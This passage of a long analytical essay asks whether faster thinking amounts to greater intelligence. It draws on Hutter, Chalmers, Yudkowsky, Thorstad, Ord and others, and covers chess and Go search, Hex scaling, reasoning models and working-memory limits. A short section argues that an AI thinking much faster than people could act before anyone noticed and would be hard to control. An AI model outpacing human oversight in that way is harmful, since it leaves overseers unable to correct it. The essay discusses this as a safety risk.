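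The step from dogs to computers is the weakest. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs more intelligent than worms. This is good evidence that speed does not explain the differences between species, but much weaker evidence about what speed would do for a mind that already has the relevant ability. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions brain emulation as a reason to doubt Walsh's argument. A computer copy of a chess player's brain can already play chess, and if it runs faster it can consider more moves in the same time.

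Everitt and colleagues also reply that an AI might overtake people by having more powerful ways of representing problems. That may be true, but it doesn't contradict Walsh, who only denies that speed alone would be enough. He agrees that faster computers have helped AI, because they let researchers use more data and larger neural networks. In those cases the researchers used the extra speed to build a different machine, which is like giving the dog a bigger brain and a better education.

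Walsh's argument therefore gives a good reason to think that speed cannot supply an ability a mind lacks, but not that speed never helps. A fast sheepdog would probably herd sheep much better than a normal one, because it could consider several responses while a sheep was turning round. Vinge mentions the remote possibility of a human-equivalent machine that runs very slowly on weak hardware. It would lose every game of chess with a time limit, but given enough time it could still play, which a dog could not.

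Walsh also argues that people become intelligent partly through years of experience and training, in which they build up intuitions and learn to apply old ideas to new situations. He doubts that a higher clock speed can replace those years. If the experience has to come from the outside world, a faster mind will still have to wait for it.

### What Chalmers assumed

Chalmers stipulated that extra speed alone, "with no other relevant changes", does not count as extra intelligence. That condition is clear enough for a single calculation but harder to apply over a career. If the fast chemist has an idea in her thousandth year of thought that she would never have had in forty, the condition doesn't settle whether that is a relevant change. Chalmers also proposes to measure intelligence by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or would produce. But a machine that answers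 in a minute and one that answers in a century produce different outputs in the first hour, so this measure includes speed unless we ignore when the outputs arrive, as Legg and Hutter's formula does.

The assumption lets Chalmers distinguish an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast. The successor then takes one year to design the next machine, which takes six months to design another, and the total stays under four years however many generations there are. If each machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the tenth successor arrives in just under four years and is about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first machine. Reaching that level would take twenty years if the machines did not also get faster. If they gained only speed, the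 tenth successor would be about a thousand times faster than the original but otherwise the same. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop such a process at some point, though perhaps far beyond human levels.

He treats brain emulation in a similar way. Beyond a certain point, making a copy of a human brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the original. But a group of copies on fast hardware might find out how to build something more intelligent much sooner than we could.

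In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) counts both faster operation and deeper thought as greater intelligence, because human thinking would be more effective if it happened a thousand times faster. At that speed, he writes, a machine could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a single day. That day would contain about two years and nine months of thought, but Einstein finished school in 1896 and published special relativity nine years later, in 1905.

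Loosemore and Chalmers mostly agree about what the fast machine would do but disagree about what to call it. But the example works because the person in it is Einstein. Many other physicists had the same nine years and did not discover relativity. At a thousand times normal speed, they would have had 9,000 years to think, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded.

### Speeding up the agent, the environment or both

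Hutter asks what happens when an agent, its environment or both run faster. Suppose a chemist never sleeps, each of her experiments takes twelve hours, and she starts the next as soon as she has a result. We can make her brain, her chemical reactions or both run ten times faster.

| What runs ten times faster | Results per day by the outside clock | Results per day by her own clock | Hours of her own thought per result |
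|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Chemist and reactions | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Chemist only | 2 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Reactions only | 20 | 20 | 1.2 |

If a scientist and her laboratory both run ten times faster, the laboratory produces ten times as many results by the outside clock, but she notices no change. She can judge speed only by comparing one thing with another, and her watch, her pulse and a boiling kettle have all sped up along with her thoughts. Hutter applies this to a society of simulated people inside a computer. They could detect a uniform speed-up only by observing the outside world, where people would seem slower "but not dumber".

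If only the chemist runs faster, she still gets two results a day by the outside clock, but she thinks about each for 120 hours instead of twelve, so she should choose her next experiment at least as well as before. By her own clock, she waits five days for each result. Hutter describes an agent in this position as more reflective but deprived of information, though she still has as much information at each decision as before. She may need only twenty hours to work out everything a result implies, and the other hundred would then not help her with that problem. Hutter suspects, but is not sure, that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

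**Only the reactions run faster.** This has the same effect as slowing the chemist down relative to her laboratory. She gets twenty results a day by either clock but has little more than an hour to think about each one. Hutter expects such decisions to be better informed and less carefully reasoned. He compares this to having very slow colleagues suddenly answer at once. The benefit depends on whether she can process the results, and at some point more of them will only pile up. It also depends on her environment not changing while she thinks. If the overheating reactor from the earlier example ran ten times faster, she would have six seconds instead of a minute to find the right valve.

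Hutter concludes that it is not easy to separate speed clearly from intelligence. Extra computation improves decisions only if the decision method uses it well. He also notes that the same puzzle arises for software as for hardware. If two programs always give the same answers but one runs faster because it is better written, it isn't obvious that the faster one is more intelligent.

One of Hutter's remarks suggests a rough test of whether a society is more intelligent than ours or only faster. If intelligence has an upper limit and people are already close to it, a more advanced society could differ from ours only in its speed and information. Outsiders could then record its affairs and understand them in slow motion. A dog watching a chess game in slow motion would presumably understand no more than it did at full speed. The test would be slow, because one day in a society running a thousand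 times faster would take nearly three years to watch. Hutter expects outsiders to lose track quite soon and intelligent contact to become impossible. In *Hutter on Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that foragers found farming societies harder to understand as those societies changed faster, but that there was no sharp point at which understanding became impossible.

### Why large differences in speed still matter

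The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), argues that time is valuable because it allows events to happen one after another. He calls this "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity. In his view, the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is a long chain of discoveries, many of which depended on earlier ones.

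Extra people cannot easily shorten such a chain, just as they cannot easily shorten a long proof. Yudkowsky points out that the chipmaker Intel could have afforded many more researchers but had not doubled their number to develop new chips in half the time. He infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones it had not made yet. But a company may have other reasons not to hire. Yudkowsky reports a colleague's suggestion that Intel may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

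Computers can complete very long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about a trillion remarks. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary processor of 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many sequential steps in a day. A processor's step is far simpler than a remark, so we can't conclude that the computer does more thinking.

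Yudkowsky also looked for evidence that thinking speed limits research. Many laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. If equipment were the main limit, he argues, they would run it around the clock, as astronomers do with large telescopes. The inference is reasonable but imperfect, since night staff cost money and some experiments run unattended. It applies better to theoretical mathematics, where researchers mostly wait for their own ideas, than to astronomy, where faster thinkers might still have to wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky accepts that fast minds may often have to wait for instruments. He still prefers to picture such a mind as a whole civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, using all the information it gets to find faster ways of acting, and thinks it misleading to picture it as a spirit trapped in a statue.

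Even so, he informally ranks better quality of thought above greater speed or brain size, and ranks both speed and size above a larger number of minds. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen to the growth of computing speed once computers were doing the research. By 2013 he thought faster hardware was unlikely to be a key continuing cause of an intelligence explosion. Processors had barely become faster at carrying out steps in sequence since 2004, and he expected more from better algorithms.

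Speed can matter a great deal to other people even if it doesn't make a mind more intelligent. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person, which would let it do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. They conclude that such an AI would be very hard for people to control. Yudkowsky asks when an AI's actions would outpace governments, which take weeks or months to react, and individuals, who take seconds or minutes. An AI with ordinary ideas could be dangerous if it carried them out before anybody noticed.

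In *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* (2019), the futurist Anders Sandberg argues that faster computing is valuable partly because results are often worth more to whoever gets them first. Competition can then lead people to sacrifice safety for speed, and they may lose control of processes that change too quickly for them to follow. He also warns that fast decisions are not necessarily better, because they may rest on little data.

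That danger comes from speed combined with competition. The fast chemist can spend five of her own days waiting for a result before she decides anything. But if a rival company employs an equally fast chemist, whoever waits may lose the patent. Both may then guess, even though each had plenty of time to think and would have decided better after one more experiment.

### Reaching a thought sooner and having more thoughts in time

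Suppose a chemist has all the data she needs to explain why her catalyst fails, but working out the explanation takes 10,000 hours of thought. At 2,000 working hours a year, she needs five years. If her brain ran a thousand times faster, she would need ten hours. As long as nothing depends on when she finishes, she reaches the same explanation at either speed, but almost five years sooner with the faster brain.

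Now suppose her factory will close in a year unless she solves the problem. At normal speed, she will do 2,000 hours of thinking by then and fail. The faster version will succeed with almost the whole year to spare. An observer who knew only the results could easily think the fast chemist was more intelligent, although the slow one, given enough time, would have reached every idea she used.

A chemist thinking at normal speed has about 80,000 hours of thought in a forty-year career, so she will never solve a problem that takes her 200,000 hours. If we judge her only by what she achieves in her lifetime, she is as unable to solve that problem as a dog is to play chess. But she would solve it if she had more time, whereas the dog probably still would not learn chess.

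This assumes that the chemist's 200,000th hour is as productive as her first. Vinge doubted that thinking could continue so steadily, and wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a "repeating tape loop" more than a person. At a thousand times normal speed, the chemist would reach that age in a few years of outside time. How much she had gained by then would depend on whether her later thoughts were better than her earlier ones.

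## More thinking and better thinking: how far one can replace the other

Suppose the chemist's catalyst could be failing for any of 10,000 possible causes, only one is the real cause, and checking each takes an hour of thought. If she checks them in random order, she needs about 5,000 hours on average. At a thousand times normal speed, that is five hours by the outside clock. An experienced colleague with an ordinary brain might see at once that only fifty are plausible. He needs about 25 hours on average, as long as the real cause is one of the fifty. If it isn't, he won't find it until he goes back to the ones he ruled out.

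Computer scientists call working through possibilities in this way "search". Judgement is knowing which possibilities to try. On this problem, the colleague's judgement helps as much as a 200-fold increase in speed, but on another problem it might help much more or not at all. Researchers have measured the trade-off between search and judgement most carefully in games, where anybody can recognise a win and a computer can play as many matches as the researchers like.

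### Looking ahead in chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and estimates how good each resulting position is. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses the example of a game in which each player always has ten possible moves. A program has to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and a million to look six ahead. A computer ten times faster can therefore look only one move further in the same time.

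Better judgement improves that rate. If the program judges at every turn that only three of the ten moves are worth considering, it examines only 729 positions to look six moves ahead. With a budget of a million positions it can look twelve moves ahead, and a tenfold increase in speed then gains it two more moves instead of one. However, it may miss the winning move if that move is among the seven it ignores.

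The mathematician Alan Turing devised a chess procedure before any computer could run it, so he carried it out by hand. It looked two moves ahead and took 15 to 30 minutes a move. A computer from 2017 could do the same work in under five milliseconds, but it would choose the same moves. Extra speed improves a program's play only if the program uses it to look further ahead or evaluate positions more carefully.

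Later programs did use it. Thompson and colleagues collected data on 31 of them from 1957 to 2019, when the computing power in use grew about a hundred-million-fold. On average, a tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 per cent. When IBM's engineers planned Deep Blue, they expected a similar gain, about 200 points from every tenfold increase in speed.

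The programs also became better written during those years. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at the world champion's level on a personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue, which reached that level a few years later with 480 specialised processors, would have needed far less hardware with better software.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

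AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017, allows a cleaner comparison. Given a position, its neural network immediately produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who is winning. A separate search procedure then uses these numbers to explore the most promising lines of play. DeepMind rated the network at 3,055 Elo points on its own and 5,185 with a few seconds of search per move.

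By the Elo formula, the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. Nobody can confirm that figure by direct play, but the gap is clearly very large. Thompson and colleagues give the human champion Shin Jinseo a rating of about 3,800. If the two sets of ratings are roughly comparable, the network alone was weaker than the best human player, and a few seconds of search made it far stronger than him.

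But even without looking ahead, the 2017 network was nearly as good as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. That version searched before every move, and DeepMind gave it a rating of 3,144.

Much of this judgement came from search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes how AlphaZero, a closely related program, learns. It starts with random play. At each stage, the network plays better with search than without it, so the program trains the network on games played with search. The network gradually learns to pick immediately the moves it previously found only by looking ahead, and searching with the improved network finds even better moves. People seem to do something similar. A chess player who once spent twenty minutes working out a sacrifice may recognise the same pattern immediately in a later game.

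### Training or thinking time in Hex

Jones wanted to know how much search a given amount of training could replace. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex is convenient because its rules stay the same on a board of any size.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played about 700 million matches. Jones anchored their ratings to an existing program that plays perfectly on these boards, then varied how many positions some of the 9 × 9 snapshots searched at each move, from one to 512.

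For every tenfold increase in training, a model needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until it was searching only a single position. Jones had expected that the same improvement would take much less computation during play than during training. His explanation for the similar amounts is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the model's play in all of them.

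Whether to spend money on training or on search depends on how often the model will be used. Suppose training costs 1,000 units and each move costs 15. Training ten times longer would raise the training cost to 10,000 and cut the cost per move to 1, so the extra training would pay for itself after about 640 moves. A company with millions of customers should therefore spend the money on training, while somebody with a single hard problem should spend it on search.

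Extra search can make up for poor training only up to a point. For any one snapshot, it helped a great deal over some range, and then the gains levelled off. A badly trained model could not reach perfect play by searching, at least not with 512 positions.

In Hex, a player with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones notes that the same thing happens in a simple contest where one player draws two random numbers, the other draws one, and the highest number wins. This suggests that extra computation in Hex might work like extra attempts at finding a good strategy. Jones treats the similarity as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games. He also saw no sudden jumps in ability of the kind that might have shown a model had learned some key idea.

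### Exponential computing, linear gains

Thompson and colleagues compared chess and Go with three economically important tasks. In all five, they found that computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve by steady amounts.

| Task | Gain with ten times more computing | Data points | Variation in performance that computing accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
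| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 5 | 87% |
| Forecasting temperature three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 22 | 94% |
| Finding oil offshore (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

Weather forecasting shows why further improvement takes so much more computation. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Making the blocks half as wide takes about eight times as much computation. The US weather service's typical error in forecasting temperature three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the computing power it used grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017.

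These figures probably overstate computing's contribution. Programmers kept inventing better methods as computers became faster, so a simple comparison between computing and performance attributes some of the gains from those methods to the hardware. The protein figure rests on only five programs, two of which were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold with very different designs. The oil figure comes from one company, after Thompson and colleagues dropped three others for lack of reliable data. They also removed the effect of wells getting harder to find over time.

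Whether the gains are linear depends partly on the scale, as in Hutter's chess example. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the 242 points gained from ten times more computing multiply them by about four. A hundred times more computing multiplies them by about sixteen. The same programs therefore improve steadily in Elo points and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. This argument doesn't work for weather forecasts, because a degree is a natural unit and a forecast's error can't fall below zero.

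### Thorstad's case against rapid growth in intelligence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses these findings to argue that machines will probably not quickly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. If intelligence grows only with the logarithm of computing power, as in the rule that Vinge considered in 2005, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

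Thorstad adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. He thinks anyone who believes this should explain what "intelligent" means and why such growth would give machines extraordinary powers. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has consistently grown exponentially.

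One candidate measure is the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. The research group METR paid programmers to do a set of tasks and timed them. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could only do tasks that take a person about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks that take a person about three hours. That is a 5,400-fold increase, or about twelve doublings, in six and a half years.

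This meets Thorstad's challenge fairly well, since hours of work are a natural unit. But it doesn't follow that GPT-5 is thousands of times more intelligent. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. It has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If its accuracy rises to 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of finishing about 690 steps, so a small gain in accuracy makes the tasks it can finish ten times longer.

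Thorstad has other reasons for doubt that do not depend on a scale. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one by the 2000s. He also argues that one slow component can hold back a whole system. If a program spends a tenth of its time on something nobody can speed up, speeding up the rest cannot make it more than ten times faster.

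Thorstad applies this to Chalmers's suggestion that a modest advantage in ability can bring a far larger advantage in what someone designs. Chalmers's example was Turing, who helped invent the computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this describes one moment at the very start of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. In both cases he accepts that rapid growth can happen for a while but questions whether it would last.

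### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose the chemist has a 1 per cent chance of finding the right explanation each time she thinks her problem through from the beginning. The chance that she fails a hundred times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so she has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and about 95 per cent in three hundred. If her chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts will not help.

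This assumes that the attempts are independent. A person who has made a mistake once is likely to make it again, and so is a machine. Suppose a model correctly answers 1 per cent of the questions in a test of a hundred. It might have a 1 per cent chance on every question, in which case a hundred attempts at each would solve about 63 of them. Or it might always solve the same question and no others, in which case a hundred attempts at each would still solve only one. The average score on a single attempt would be 1 per cent in both cases, so nobody could use it to tell them apart.

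The chemist also has to recognise the right explanation when she thinks of it. Suppose she has a quick test that always accepts the right explanation but also accepts 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Because wrong explanations are much more common, the first one to pass is wrong about two times in three, and making more attempts doesn't help. If she has no test, she might choose the explanation she reaches most often. But if she reaches the right one 40 per cent of the time and one tempting mistake 45 per cent of the time, more attempts make her more likely to choose the mistake.

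Being able to check part of an answer helps far more than speed. If someone has a 1 per cent chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right, and can check only the final answer, each attempt at the whole problem has a one in 10²⁰ chance of success. If they can check each step before going on to the next, they need about a thousand attempts at single steps in total. Ashby's calculation about components that can be settled separately works in the same way.

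A machine rarely has exactly zero chance of succeeding at a task, unless it provably can't do the task in the number of steps it is given. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof of a theorem far beyond its ability. But if that probability is one in 10²⁰, nobody can make enough attempts, and for practical purposes the model cannot prove the theorem.

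### Giving language models longer to think

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. Since 2024, developers have sold "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers can use more computation for this training or for the finished model's thinking on each question, which engineers call inference-time computation.

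In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from longer thinking with those from more reinforcement learning. He used published charts showing how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored on a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils. Giving o1 a hundred times more computation at inference time raised its score from about 20 to about 80 per cent. In the middle of that range, each doubling of thinking time added about nine percentage points. Ord estimates that OpenAI would have needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to produce the same rise from 20 to 80 per cent.

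Later models fitted this pattern. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third as many tokens. Ord also compared two Anthropic models, the newer of which was probably the older one with reasoning added. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only a little better. Most of its improvement came from chains of thought about thirty times as long.

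Ord concludes that the longer chains help by "allowing the model more time to solve the problem", without making it more intelligent. But the effects of time and intelligence are hard to separate. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning enabled the model to use the longer chains productively. An extra hour of thinking helps a chess master more than a beginner, and knowing how to use that hour well is surely part of being good at chess. The model also needs a context window long enough to hold its notes.

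Extra time doesn't always help. Ord mentions that some models stop improving before they reach 80 per cent, or improve more slowly. Longer thought can even make a model less accurate when it keeps revising its answer. Suppose its first answer is right 80 per cent of the time, and each revision corrects a fifth of its wrong answers but replaces a tenth of its right ones with wrong ones. After one revision it is right 76 per cent of the time, and after many it settles at about 67 per cent. Endless revision would be better than keeping the first answer only if each revision spoiled fewer than one in twenty right answers.

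Ord expected reinforcement learning to become too expensive soon. He estimated that matching the improvement between one generation of GPT models and the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. His estimate assumed, partly because of Jones's work on Hex, that a thousandfold increase in thinking time equals a hundredfold increase in ordinary training. But Jones's ratio was a fifteenfold increase in thinking time for a tenfold increase in training, which implies only about a 225-fold increase for a hundredfold one. With that figure, Ord's method still gives a large increase, but one of about 50,000-fold instead of a millionfold.

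He also wrote that improvement from pretraining had stalled. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, when a model learns to predict text. It is closer to judgement than to search, because the model has to guess what comes next without working anything out first. OpenAI has since published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Progress in pretraining had therefore not ended, although these figures don't show whether bigger computers, better data or better methods were responsible.

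### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A model that answers more questions correctly after reinforcement learning may have learned to do something new, or it may have become more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. To find out which, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the "base" models they started from. They gave each model up to about a thousand attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

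The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

In an invented example, a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of a hundred problems. Reinforcement learning raises that chance to 90 per cent for sixty of them but leaves the model unable to solve the other forty.

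| Attempts per problem | Problems the base model solves | Problems the trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 54 |
| 18 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 99 | 60 |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs an answer on the first attempt, but someone who can easily check a hundred answers would do better with the base model.

Lucky guesses might explain part of the result, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 of these and gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound solutions to 23. They found a similar pattern in programming, where a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

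Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did add new reasoning. They don't claim that reinforcement learning can never do this, and suggest that much more of it, or training in which a model acts and sees the results over many turns, might work better.

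Games provide a reason to expect this. AlphaZero began with random play and reached superhuman strength through reinforcement learning alone. The random player could already have played any winning game by luck, but not in any feasible number of attempts. If raising the chance of success from one in 10²⁰ to 90 per cent is only an improvement in reliability, then no training ever adds an ability. A more useful question is how many attempts the earlier model would need. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, it often needed about a hundred, which is feasible.

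*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 reply by other researchers, defends the opposite conclusion, that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. A curriculum normally means starting with easier problems and moving on to harder ones. This could plausibly help because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. Practice on easier problems may raise its chance of solving the hard one from practically zero to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning can then raise it further.

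Scores for models from the largest companies show how much training after pretraining matters, but they can't settle this dispute. The Anthropic scientist Jared Kaplan compared several models' pretraining error with their scores on a general index of capability. In the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same error, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower error than o3 but scores twelve points lower. Such an index would rise whether reinforcement learning gave models new abilities or made them reliable at old ones.

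The dispute is still open for the largest models, because Yue and colleagues mostly tested models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and developers have used far more reinforcement learning since. Repeating the comparison on a current model would require its base version, which the leading companies rarely release.

### Better algorithms and the price of thought

Each of these exchange rates holds only for a particular method. In the chess example, a program that considered three moves instead of ten gained twice as much from the same increase in speed. If researchers keep finding better methods, Thompson and colleagues' figures describe what past progress required and may be a poor guide to the future.

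In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had usually assumed. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if companies do not train much larger models.

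Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, tried to measure this progress from outside the companies. Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100 per cent. Ho and colleagues used models with scores on more than one test to place all the tests and models on a single scale. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level on that scale falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, training that costs $1,000 now would cost about $167 in a year and less than $5 in three years.

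Estimates of this kind vary a lot. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier figure of threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher figures describe how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. If the first model to reach some level used compute wastefully, later models that match it with less will look like a huge advance.

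"Better algorithms" also includes better training text, as well as better ways of thinking. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's methods with every year's text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for large models, much of the progress is like giving the chemist better textbooks. By Chollet's definition, a system that does better because it learned from more or better material is not thereby more intelligent.

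Some new methods help only when there is a lot of computing power. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is an example. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the model. This makes it harder to say what better algorithms could achieve if computing power stopped growing.

The answer matters for Thorstad's argument. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes models of AI progress that depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. More AI researchers can then run on the same computers and raise efficiency further, so progress accelerates without new hardware. If r is below 1, progress slows. Diminishing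 returns of the kind Thorstad describes lower r, but they prevent acceleration only if they push it below 1.

Davidson accepts that methods which need large computers make past estimates of r too high. He thinks the error is probably small, because companies seem to compare each new model with one from only a few months or a year before. In an example with made-up numbers, a company trains a model with three times the computation it used the year before and measures a threefold gain in efficiency. Without the extra computation, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. He asks companies to publish the figures needed to check this.

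Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which use computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Ten times as much labour with the same computing power would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both would make it ten times as fast. METR had estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computers. The formula treats all labour alike, so it does not account for the possibility that better researchers would need fewer experiments.

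## Working memory: whether holding more allows new thoughts

Faster thinking gives the chemist more time to think, but she can still consider only a few facts at once. Suppose her catalyst fails only when the gas is hot, damp, under high pressure and contaminated with a trace of sulphur, all at the same time. If she could consider only two conditions at once, she might check every pair, find each one harmless and conclude that the gas was not to blame. Checking pairs for another hundred years would not help her. More working memory might therefore let her think of an explanation that she would not reach with more time alone.

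### Chunks and the limit on them

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that people can hold about seven chunks in mind at once. Nelson Cowan later lowered the figure to about four, because he thought people reached seven only when they could group the items or repeat them silently.

Grouping makes a big difference, since a familiar word is one chunk however many letters it has. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, point out that the limit seems to apply to the number of separate units, however much information each contains. Hearing "cat" conveys one bit if the listener knows it was one of two equally likely words, and five bits if it was one of 32, but it is one chunk in both cases.

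An experienced chemist can therefore hold more in four places than a student can. "Sulphur poisoning" is one chunk for her, while the student may need all four places for the steps involved. Her advantage comes from what she has learned, and her working memory may be no larger than the student's.

Psychologists disagree about what limits working memory. Items may fade before a person can use them, compete for a limited mental resource, or interfere with one another. If interference is the cause, room for more items might not help much, because each new item would make the others harder to use.

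### Relating several variables at once

Holding items in mind is different from using them together. When you add 79 and 86 in your head, you store the result for the units while you add the tens. Storing that result is separate from adding, which uses two numbers together to determine a third. Halford and colleagues argue that thought is limited by relational complexity, the number of variables a person must relate at once.

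Suppose your choice of restaurant depends only on how much money you have. You then have to relate two variables, money and restaurant. If you also spend more on important occasions, but mainly when you have plenty of money, you must relate a third, the importance of the occasion. If hunger also makes you spend more, unless you are very poor, you must relate four.

A long task can have low relational complexity. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each is easy. A short puzzle can be much harder, such as "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" The answer is Wednesday. Everybody knows the days of the week, but no part of the puzzle means much until you relate it to the other parts. Halford and colleagues therefore rate a task by its most complex step, assuming that people use the least demanding method available.

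In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and other psychologists looked for the limit by asking people to complete written descriptions to match bar charts. Each chart showed how several causes combined to produce a result. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one cause depends on another. For example, heat might damage a catalyst more in damp gas than in dry gas. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference depends on a third cause, such as pressure. People have to consider the causes together to solve such problems.

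The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that 30 academics were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than guessing with five-way interactions. A typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers put the human limit at about four variables. They seem to have counted only the causes, whereas the count in the restaurant example also includes the outcome.

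In the university's announcement, Halford added that we would be unable to understand a world with five dimensions. That doesn't follow from the experiment. Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces by writing equations and working on a few terms at a time.

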